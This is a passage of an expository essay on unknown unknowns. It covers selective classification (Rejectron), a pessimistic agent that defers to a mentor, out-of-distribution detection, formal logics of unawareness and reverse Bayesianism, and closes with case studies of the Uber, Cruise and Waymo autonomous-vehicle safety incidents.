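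Suppose a hospital has 100 candidate rules for recognizing pneumonia, one of which is correct. A program answers only when all the remaining rules agree. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", is given the right answer and discards the rules that were wrong. Each time it declines, it eliminates at least one rule, so it declines at most 99 times. It never discards the correct rule, so it never makes a mistake, however unusual the patients are.

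This guarantee requires the correct rule to be on the list. If it isn't, all 100 rules may agree on a wrong answer for the man with the fourth disease. The program then gives that answer with full confidence instead of declining, so nobody corrects it. The limit on declining also fails for some very simple problems. Suppose patients are ill above a certain temperature, and the program has been told only that the cut-off is between 37 and 40 degrees. Someone can present a patient at 38.5, then another inside whatever gap remains, and so on forever, and the program must decline each time.

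Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this endless sequence by letting the program see a batch of new inputs, without labels, before it decides which to decline. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples.
2. It searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
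3. If it finds one, it declines every input on which the two disagree, then searches again among the rest.
4. It stops when no such rule disagrees on more than a small share ε of the new inputs.

This works because the true rule, though unknown, agrees with the classifier on all the training examples. If the classifier were wrong about more than a share ε of the new inputs, the true rule would be one of the rules the search is meant to find, so the search could not have stopped.

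One example in the Rejectron paper is COVID-19 in lung scans. Suppose a classifier trained on older scans labels a hundred similar new ones as normal, and another rule fits the older scans equally well but labels the new ones as abnormal. The older scans give no reason to prefer either rule, so Rejectron declines to classify the whole group. If ε were 1%, a single such scan in a batch of a thousand would not be enough to trigger a rejection.

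For n labelled examples and n new inputs, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the program gives wrong answers on at most 2ε* of inputs from the new source and declines at most ε* of inputs from the old one, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how complicated the rules can be. With d = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples of each kind, the program gives wrong answers on at most 7% of new inputs and declines at most 3.5% of familiar ones. If d were a million, which is not unusual for a neural network, the same guarantee would require about 180 billion examples. The square root makes the guarantee weaker than the usual ones for unchanged data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a much better guarantee is impossible for some classes of rules.

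They tried the idea on handwritten letters, training on lower case and testing on a mixture of lower case and capitals. A version that chooses what to decline without using labels was highly accurate on the letters it kept, and most of those it declined were capitals. In another test, an adversary found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. The repetition defeats methods that decide what to decline without looking at the new inputs, but makes the errors easy for this algorithm to find.

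The share of new inputs the program declines is at most the share of familiar inputs it declines plus the distance between the sources of the new and familiar inputs. This distance is 1 if the sources have nothing in common, so the program may then decline everything. Declining unfamiliar inputs is sometimes right, but it can be unfair. If a face recognition program declines mostly dark-skinned people because its training photographs showed mostly light-skinned ones, Goldwasser and colleagues would prefer better photographs or no such program.

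The true rule must also belong to the class that the algorithm searches, and it must stay the same. A rule that labels lung scans "normal" or "abnormal" stays the same when COVID-19 appears, because a scan with COVID-19 was always abnormal. A rule that chooses among influenza, pneumonia and tuberculosis has to change, because none of the three is the right answer for the man with the fourth disease. The theorem therefore covers unfamiliar inputs only if their correct category is already listed.

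### An agent that plans for the worst

Declining is harder for a system that acts continuously, such as one that runs a power grid. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that receives rewards for its actions and can hand any decision to a *mentor*, such as an experienced engineer. At each step it does the following:

1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every model in a large class of models of the world.
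2. It selects the most probable models until together they cover more than a share β of the total probability, such as 95%.
3. It works out the lowest expected reward that each plan could have under any of the selected models, and prefers the plan for which this is highest.
4. If the mentor might do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor choose.

Now take an event E that has never happened, such as a nationwide blackout caused by an unusual sequence of switches. The designers needn't have thought of it. The theorem states that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

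1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model of the world, and c_E is a constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, so does this guarantee.

The proof relies on a hypothetical model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before E fit both models equally well, so if β is high enough, the hypothetical model probably stays among the selected models. Any plan that would cause E at the next step then has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or calls the engineer.

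The product c_E × w(μ) is the twin's initial probability. If that is one in a million, a β of 99% guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure of avoiding the blackout, the designers would have to set β at 99.999999%. The guarantee improves if the engineer runs the grid for a while before the agent takes over, because the agent can then learn which models are roughly right.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the pessimistic agent does at least as well as the mentor and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero, so its pessimism does not paralyse it. It can also do better. In their example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

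The "unknown unknowns" in their title are unknown to the designers, but the agent's models represent them. The theorem requires the class of models to contain both the true model and its twin, so the agent already gives the blackout some probability. The theory therefore includes no unmodelled situations in Dietterich's sense. The result is still valuable because the designers don't have to list the disasters or even be able to describe them, though they must supply a class of models large enough to include every disaster that matters.

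Cohen and Hutter suggest using the class of all models that a computer could, roughly speaking, simulate. This makes the assumption easy to accept, but the calculations become impossible in practice, as they do with the prior that covers every hypothesis a program can express. A practical approximation would leave out some models, and the proof would no longer cover a disaster if its twin model were one of those left out.

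The theorem applies to good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. Connecting the first offshore wind farm to the grid is unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the engineer. This limitation seems acceptable on a power grid, where the engineer is available and the decision can wait, but much less so in a car at 70 miles an hour. The theorem also gives no protection if the engineer causes the blackout herself, or if a similar one has happened before.

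### What detectors do in practice

Engineers seldom have a guarantee of any of these kinds. They usually use a trained neural network to compute a score for each input, and treat the input as unfamiliar if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposed the explanation mentioned earlier, that the largest raw score works fairly well because the network detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Part of the evidence comes from a network trained on six kinds of object and tested on four others. Training had pushed the familiar images outwards from the centre of the network's feature space, while most of the new ones stayed near the middle. A detector that looks for outliers therefore searches the wrong region. This fits the test Dietterich reports, in which outlier detectors did no better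 than guessing.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a familiar object should cause false alarms, because it removes some of the object's usual features. For example, the detector may treat a listed mayfly as new if a leaf covers half of it. Lang (2024) calls the opposite error the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. The more a new category resembles a familiar one, the more likely the classifier is to confuse them with high confidence.

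The earlier results for the largest raw score, from 0.73 to 0.91, show that meeting Liu and colleagues' guarantee would mean rejecting many familiar items. If the scores of familiar and novel items follow bell curves of equal width, a detector at 0.91 has to reject about 40% of familiar items to catch 95% of novel ones, and a detector at 0.73 has to reject about 78%. Rejecting only 20%, as in the worked example, would require a detector at about 0.96.

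Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better versions of these scores won't solve the problem. Some detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about the label, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Neither directly measures whether the input came from a different source, so Li and colleagues conclude that some errors will remain however good the measurements are. They also argue that larger models, more data, combined scores and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs don't remove this mismatch, and that generative models have limitations of their own.

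This develops the objection that "uncertain is not unknown", and it seems right about detection. The objection matters less if the hospital wants to avoid wrong diagnoses. A familiar but ambiguous X-ray should also go to a doctor, so the uncertainty score is useful for that purpose. The score fails in the recurring problem cases, where the input is new and the classifier is confident. Language models had similar trouble with the Arctic questions that had no right answer.

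### What each result needs in advance

| Result | What somebody must supply | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Open space risk (Scheirer and colleagues) | Features, a distance that counts as near, and an outer limit | Fewer labels far from the training data, but no detection rate |
| Alarm threshold (Liu and colleagues) | Unlabelled data containing the same sort of novel items, and an upper limit on their share | A chosen detection rate |
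| Detection from familiar data alone (Fang and colleagues) | Restrictions on what novel inputs can be like, and a rich enough family of classifiers | Learnability in some cases, and a proof of impossibility in others |
| "Knows what it knows" learning | Candidate rules that include the right one, and the right answer after each "I don't know" | Accurate answers and a limit on declining |
| Rejectron (Goldwasser and colleagues) | A class of rules that includes the right one, and a batch of new inputs | Few errors on new inputs, and few familiar inputs declined |
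| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Models that include the true world and its twin for each disaster, and a mentor | A high probability of not being the first to cause a given disaster |

None of the methods a hospital could run would reliably detect the first patient with a new disease if his X-ray looked like pneumonia. But if a hundred such patients arrived in a month, and the program only had to decide whether each scan was normal, Rejectron might decline to classify the whole group. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that recognizing such a group would be useful even in hindsight, because doctors could then start looking for the disease.

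## The logic of being unaware of a possibility

A doctor who sees a hundred puzzling scans in a month may suspect a new disease without knowing what it is. Before she saw the scans, she wasn't thinking about new diseases at all. Logicians and economists call her earlier state *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind, as opposed to being unsure whether it holds. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes this state from risk and ambiguity, where a person can at least list the relevant possibilities.

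Economists care about this partly because of contracts. When the economist Oliver Hart hired a builder for his own house, he didn't foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway he wanted. Two people can't agree in advance who will pay for a problem that neither has thought of. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that, under some natural assumptions, the usual mathematical description of knowledge can't represent people who are unaware of a possibility.

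### The standard picture

The usual description starts with a set Ω of *states*, each a complete account of how things might be. An *event* is a set of states, such as those in which a patient has influenza, and ¬E is the set of all states outside E. In each state, the agent considers certain states possible, and she knows E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. K(E) and U(E) are also events, so she can know them or be unaware of them too.

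Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a variation on the Sherlock Holmes story about a dog that didn't bark. In their version, a dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. The intruder is a man in state a and a dog in state b, and there is no intruder in state c. In states a and b, Dr Watson hears the animal and knows what has happened. In state c he hears nothing and draws no conclusion, so he still considers all three states possible.

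In state c, Watson doesn't know that a man has broken in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, since for all he knows he is in state a, where he would know. This double ignorance looks like unawareness, as if he had never thought of a burglar. But Watson never knows that he is in state c, and he always knows that he doesn't know this, so he seems to be aware of state c. Since c is the only state in which he is unaware of the burglar, he would be aware of his own unawareness of the burglar while being unaware of the burglar, which makes no sense.

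### The proof

The theorem shows that the trouble isn't peculiar to Watson. It uses four assumptions:

- Someone who is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a particular event: K(U(E)) = ∅.
- Someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- Everyone knows whatever is true in all states: K(Ω) = Ω.

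Suppose a doctor in 2018 is unaware of the possibility that her patient has COVID-19. This means that she hasn't thought of such a disease, not that she couldn't define the word. If somebody asked her what COVID-19 was, she would know at once that she didn't know. The contradiction then goes like this:

1. She is unaware of COVID-19, so she is also unaware of her unawareness of it.
2. Someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know that she doesn't know it. So she doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness.
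3. But nobody in any state ever knows of such an unawareness. "She doesn't know of her unawareness" is therefore true in every state.
4. So there is something true in every state that she doesn't know.
5. Everyone knows whatever is true in every state, so no such doctor can exist.

In symbols,

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

The agent is never unaware of anything.

### Which assumption to give up

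The assumption that people know everything that is true in all states seems demanding. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the doctor in 2018 knows that if her patient has COVID-19, then he has COVID-19. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues for abandoning this assumption and proposes a revised version that leaves room for unawareness.

Dropping it doesn't help much, however. The doctor is aware of influenza, so she surely knows that if her patient has influenza, he has influenza. That sentence is true in every state, and so is "if he has COVID-19, he has COVID-19." Since an event is a set of states, both sentences express the same event, Ω, and she must know both or neither. Dekel and colleagues use this to prove a second theorem, which requires the agent to know only the obvious truths about things she is aware of. If she is unaware of even one thing, she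 is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Whether unawareness rules out knowledge depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to work out whether it is true. Most people know that there are more than four stars, but few were attending to the number of stars a minute ago. If awareness means attention, people know a great deal that they are unaware of. The language model that can explain the potato in the tailpipe but doesn't mention it to the stranded driver is in a similar position.

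Some economists go further and define unawareness as not knowing something and not knowing that one doesn't know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects with the example of an investor who wrongly believes he knows that a firm is profitable. Because the firm isn't profitable, he doesn't know that it is, and because he thinks he knows, he doesn't know that he doesn't. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability even though he has been thinking about it, and so treats a confident error as an unmodelled situation. Holliday adds that the investor may instead be unaware of a sophisticated kind of fraud that his checks couldn't rule out. Holliday rejects the assumption that unawareness always brings this double ignorance, and shows that slightly weakening one of the axioms is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

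Fritz and Lederman also question why the assumptions should hold in every state, since some states are in a model only to describe what the agent can't rule out. One of their examples has four states. In state 1 the agent considers all four possible and lacks the concepts to tell 2, 3 and 4 apart. In state 2 she knows where she is and can single out state 2, but can't tell 3 from 4, and states 3 and 4 work the same way. In state 1 she is unaware of the event {2}, and all the assumptions of the theorem hold there. One of them fails in state 3, where she knows that she is unaware of {2}. Fritz and Lederman accept this because nobody is using state 3 to describe a real situation. This is a legitimate way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, though it means that in state 1 the agent considers a state possible that makes little sense on its own.

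They argue more generally that a set of states is a crude way to describe a thought. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so the standard model treats them as the same event. It therefore implies that someone who had never heard of black holes would be aware of both or of neither. Dekel and colleagues make the related point that the states are supposed to be both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of the world, but an agent who is unaware of something must have less complete descriptions than the analyst.

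### Lists of sentences

One repair gives each agent a list of the sentences she is aware of. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985; full version 1988) proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before she can have beliefs about it. She *implicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if it is also on her list.

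The doctor in 2018 then implicitly knows that if her patient has COVID-19, he has COVID-19, but she doesn't explicitly know it, because no sentence about COVID-19 is on her list. She does explicitly know that if he has influenza, he has influenza. The two sentences are true in the same states, but only the one about influenza is on her list, so the theorem no longer applies.

The list can contain any sentences, which makes the method very flexible. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests that the method could even describe someone who stops reading search results once she finds a good one, since her list may include "A and B" but not "B and A". Most researchers require that an agent be aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic statement in it, and that her list be the same in all the states she considers possible.

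Schipper objects that it is strange to attribute implicit knowledge to anyone. It would allow Isaac Newton to say that he knew the theory of relativity but wasn't aware of it. Some explain implicit knowledge as what an agent would know if she became aware of the subject, but whatever made her aware might also give her new information. Schipper concedes that the criticism is less fair when the aim is to describe limited powers of reasoning, which was part of the original purpose.

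### Layers of description

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) uses several sets of states instead of one, and some describe the world in a richer vocabulary than others. In one example, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce that by $20, but hasn't thought of an innovation that might add $20. A possible buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit.

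There are four layers. The top one describes both the lawsuit and the innovation, one below it describes only the lawsuit, another only the innovation, and the bottom one neither. Whatever is true in the top layer, the states the owner considers possible are all in the layer that describes only the lawsuit. In that layer, the statement that the firm will make the innovation is neither true nor false, because the innovation can't be described there.

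This blocks the proof at step 3. The owner never knows that he is unaware of the innovation, but "he doesn't know of his unawareness" is now true only in layers that can describe the innovation. Since it isn't true in every state, he can fail to know it and still know everything that is true in every state. Heifetz and colleagues can therefore keep all four assumptions, but they have to change what "not" means. The negation of an event no longer contains every state outside it, because some states are in layers that can't describe the event.

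The example also shows that unawareness can change what people do. At $100 a share, the owner thinks he is selling something worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks she is getting something worth $100 or $120. In the standard theory, different information alone doesn't lead rational people to trade if they know each other to be rational, because an offer to sell warns the buyer that the seller may know something bad. Here the offer doesn't warn the buyer, because she can't suspect a lawsuit she has never thought of.

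Halpern and Rêgo note in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* that, under the two usual restrictions, the layered model is a special case of the model with lists of sentences. Both models consistently describe someone who is unaware of a possibility, but an analyst who knows about the lawsuit and the innovation has to write the description. If the buyer saw the model, she would learn of the lawsuit.

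### Knowing that something is missing

A family doctor who refers a patient to a cancer specialist knows that the specialist has thought of treatments she hasn't. She can't say which ones, because if she could, she would be aware of them. Halpern and Rêgo describe this by letting sentences contain "there is some x such that". Writing X for explicit knowledge and A for awareness, they distinguish

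X(∃x ¬A(x)) from ∃x X(¬A(x)).

The left-hand sentence means that the doctor knows there is something she is unaware of, while the right-hand one means that there is a particular thing she knows she is unaware of. The first can be true when the second is false, just as someone can know that a lottery has a winner without knowing who won.

In every state of the four-state example, there is some distinction that the agent can't draw, so in state 1 she knows that she is missing one. But no single distinction is missing in all four states, so she can't know that any particular distinction is missing.

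In Halpern and Rêgo's first logic, an agent could be certain that she was aware of everything, or certain that she wasn't, but she couldn't be in doubt. All states used the same language, and she was aware of the same things in every state she considered possible, so she was aware of everything in all of them or in none. Their paper *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) fixes this by letting different states have different languages. A doctor who is aware of three diseases can then consider possible both a state where there are only those three and a state where there is a fourth.

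This kind of doubt can affect decisions. Schipper describes a result by Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung, in which purely speculative trade disappears if people always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. A buyer with this doubt would wonder why the owner was so willing to sell. She still wouldn't know to ask about lawsuits, because her doubt, like the catch-all hypothesis, doesn't specify what she is missing.

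### Old odds and a new possibility

Suppose somebody does tell the doctor about the fourth disease. How should her other probabilities change? Bayes' rule doesn't answer this, because it only redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called "reverse Bayesianism". As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, any two of the old events E and F must satisfy

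p₁(E) / p₁(F) = p₀(E) / p₀(F),

where p₀ is the probability before the discovery and p₁ the probability after it.

The diagnosis program started with probabilities of 0.6 for influenza, 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.1 for tuberculosis. If the fourth disease gets 0.2, the others share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions, which gives 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, so influenza is still twice as likely as pneumonia. The name fits because ordinary updating by Bayes' rule would reverse this step, restoring the original probabilities if a test then ruled out the fourth disease.

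Karni and Vierø derived the rule from axioms about how a person chooses before and after the discovery. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a key axiom is that becoming aware of more doesn't change the person's attitude to risk. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Takashi Hayashi had a similar result in 2012, and that later work by Karni and Vierø covers people who expect to become aware of new things.

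The rule specifies how the doctor should handle the diseases she already had in mind, but a person still has to supply the 0.2 and the symptoms of the new disease.

Philosophers have disputed even the claim that old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities. In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and thinks that all coins of its type have a lion on the tails side. She gives heads, tails and "the lion comes up" a probability of one half each. Then she learns that some of these coins have a different picture on the tails side. Heads and tails should stay at one half, but the probability of the lion should fall. This changes the ratio of heads to lion, although the rule requires it to stay the same. A defender can reply that the old possibility was tails, which has now split in two, but she had treated tails and the lion as the same event, so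 her old probabilities don't show which should keep its value. Mahtani doubts that any restriction of the rule gives the right answer in every case.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson offer a different sort of case. A man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair, rather than just being close friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely compared with a close friendship, because there is an innocent explanation for the visit.

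The health centre without a CT scanner could have the same problem. Suppose its records show 60 patients with asthma and 40 with pneumonia. A doctor then thinks of lung cancer for the first time and realizes that it would explain 20 of the pneumonia cases and none of the asthma cases. The sensible new figures are 60 for asthma, 20 for pneumonia and 20 for lung cancer, so asthma goes from one and a half times as common as pneumonia to three times as common. Keeping the old ratio of asthma to pneumonia would give 48 for asthma and 32 for pneumonia, with 20 for lung cancer.

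The usual reply is that in such cases the person becomes aware of a possibility and learns something at the same time. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, point out that telling someone about a possibility can give her information as well as widen her awareness. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats these as separate steps. The person first extends her beliefs to include the new possibility, then updates in the ordinary way on whatever she has learned from discovering it. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which she has learned nothing from the discovery.

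This reply saves the rule but makes it much less useful. The centre's records didn't change when the doctor thought of cancer, and she did no new tests. If rereading old records counts as learning, then almost any change in the proportions can be attributed to learning. The rule is then only a default for discoveries that have no bearing on the old possibilities, which excludes the discovery of a disease that doctors have been mistaking for pneumonia.

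It also matters who mentions the new possibility. A seller may bring it up because of its effect on the buyer's beliefs, and keeping the old proportions could then conflict with what she knows about his motives. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* handles this in a model of contracts by applying the rule of keeping proportions only to the kinds of seller or employee that the newly informed party can't rule out.

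### Actions nobody has thought of

An agent can also be unaware of something it could do. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), by Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena, adapts Markov decision processes to this case. Ordinarily the agent knows all its actions and learns what they lead to. Here it starts out unaware of some useful actions, but it can take a special action called "explore", which sometimes reveals a new one.

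Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on how its chance of success changes after repeated failures. Let D(t) be the chance that the t-th attempt finds the missing action when all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that it never finds the action is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × (1 − D(3)) × …

If none of the D(t) is 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite, and the chance of having found nothing after 99 attempts is 1%. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the product is one half, so the agent has only an even chance of ever finding the action.

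An infinite sum guarantees eventual success, but not within a reasonable time. To do that, the sum must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... does. If it grows much more slowly, reaching 99% certainty can take more attempts than any machine could make.

Once the agent has found an action, it still has to learn what the action does. An earlier algorithm, RMAX, solves this problem by assuming that anything the agent hasn't tried enough is as rewarding as possible, so the agent tries it. This is the opposite of how Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent works. RMAX suits a game better than a power grid, where trying a newly discovered action once might cause a blackout.

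Modeling discovery as an "explore" action also leaves out the hardest part, which is coming up with the missing action. In the mathematics, that action is already specified, and exploring reveals it with a certain probability. A real robot would have to produce it, for instance by trying random joint movements. An engineer who knows which movements are possible can design such a search, but one who doesn't know what is missing can't easily determine D(t) or whether the sum is infinite.

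In 2019, Craig Innes and Alex Lascarides described an agent that may begin unaware of some of its possible actions and some of the variables that determine how well it does. It learns from its own trials and from an expert, whose advice may mention an action or variable new to the agent. The agent then adds the new action or variable to its model and keeps as much as it can of what it has learned. They show that the agent ends up behaving optimally, provided the expert is aware of the actions and variables the agent lacks.

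## Unknown unknowns in the safety of deployed systems

An expert can fill the gaps in an agent's model only if she is paying attention. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman supervising a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a video streaming on her phone when the car hit and killed a pedestrian. The designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The safety argument for taking unknown unknowns seriously has four premises and a conclusion:

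1. Systems in use meet situations that their models leave out.
2. Some of these situations can cause serious harm.
3. In some of them, the system gives no warning that anything is wrong.
4. Testing cannot list them all in advance.
5. So safety requires some measures that work without a list.

The first premise is Dietterich's claim that every AI system acts on an incomplete model, and few engineers would dispute it. Whether the second holds depends on the system, since a classifier of stream insects is unlikely to kill anyone. The third and fourth are more open to challenge. If a system always gave a warning, a person could take over each time, and if testing could find every dangerous situation, engineers could deal with them one by one. The conclusion also needs an unlisted assumption that such measures exist and do more good than harm. Switching off a power grid, for example, would prevent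 unmodelled failures but would also leave everyone who relies on it without electricity.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact from the car's data.

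The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road about 350 feet ahead. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then alternated between "other" and "vehicle". It then labelled her a bicycle, switched to "other" once more, and returned to "bicycle". It never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road.

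"Other" was a catch-all category, and the designers had to decide how the software would model the behavior of objects in it. They had it treat these objects as standing still, so it ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. A catch-all hypothesis in a list of diagnoses poses the same problem.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a crash was imminent. Uber had worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard for no reason, so the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It didn't alert her during that second. By the end of it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. The operator, who had been looking down for five of the last six seconds,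 turned the wheel just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Even within Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in less than half of the original 350 feet. It only needed to slow down for something it couldn't identify.

The crash is imperfect evidence for the third premise, because the changing labels were a sign that the object didn't fit any of the categories well, although nobody had designed the software to treat them as a warning. The crash is better evidence for the fourth premise. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. By the 3/p rule, even a record of no deaths over that distance would show only that the cars' death rate was less than about 500 times that of human drivers.

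### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultants Exponent. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) pieced the events together from both reports and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

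The taxi had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software didn't account for that possibility. It lost track of her soon after they collided. It then braked for an unidentified object in its lane, which it assumed might be a person, but too late to avoid hitting her.

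The collision software mistook the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. According to Cruise, a map error also kept the software from recognizing that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi set off again and dragged the pedestrian some 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The taxi stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise it might have gone on for 100 feet.

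This case supports the third premise much better than Tempe does. At the decisive moment, the software had assigned a cause to the impact, and nothing in the system delayed the taxi while someone checked that cause. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the parts had apparently worked as designed.

### School buses in Austin

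American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its lights while children get on or off. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation called *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo runs a large fleet of driverless taxis.

Officials in Texas counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in Austin from the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo assured the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place, according to a letter from the district quoted in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to change the software again. It said there had been no collisions and that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week, according to Carrier Management (2026).

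On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators reported that this time a human error in remote assistance allowed the car to pass, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB had also begun investigating a pass on 25 March.

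A stopped school bus is a highly foreseeable hazard. In 2018, operators of Uber's test cars could use a tablet to record events of interest outside the car, and the NTSB gives a stopped school bus as an example. If Waymo's cars handle thousands of stopped school buses a week, their software presumably represents them too. But Waymo had failed to find, or to fix, the particular conditions in which its cars didn't stop for them. Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall didn't fully solve the problem.

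### Does the phrase excuse neglect?

These cases suggest a serious objection to talking about "unknown unknowns" at all. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between intersections and that their training had prepared them for it. The NTSB wrote that such pedestrians "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in a city. If Uber had called the woman in Tempe an unknown unknown, it would have implied that nobody could have known about a risk its own staff knew about.

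Cruise came close to doing this. According to Koopman, employees used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" to describe the demand that the taxi keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact. The chief executive justified keeping the rest of the fleet on the road by calling the collision an extremely rare event and an "edge case". Aerospace companies had used "unk-unks" in much the same way. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent concluded the taxi could not have predicted the accident. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

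The objection is right about blame, and it is a good reason to always specify who didn't know about a risk. The car didn't brake because the software's model didn't account for the pedestrian in Tempe. Uber was at fault because such pedestrians were familiar to the people in the cars. A company that mentions only the gap in the model leaves out the reason it was at fault.

Whether an accident was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Any engineer could have foreseen that a person might be under the car after a collision, which is enough to write a rule against moving until someone has checked. No engineer would have predicted the exact sequence, in which a pedestrian stopped for oncoming traffic, was hit by a car in the next lane, landed partly on the taxi's hood and ended up under its left front wheel. Cruise may therefore be right that the details were unforeseeable,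 but that would not excuse the failure. After the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and its description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, mentions a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". A repair that addressed only that description could still let the taxi drive off after it misclassified a different collision.

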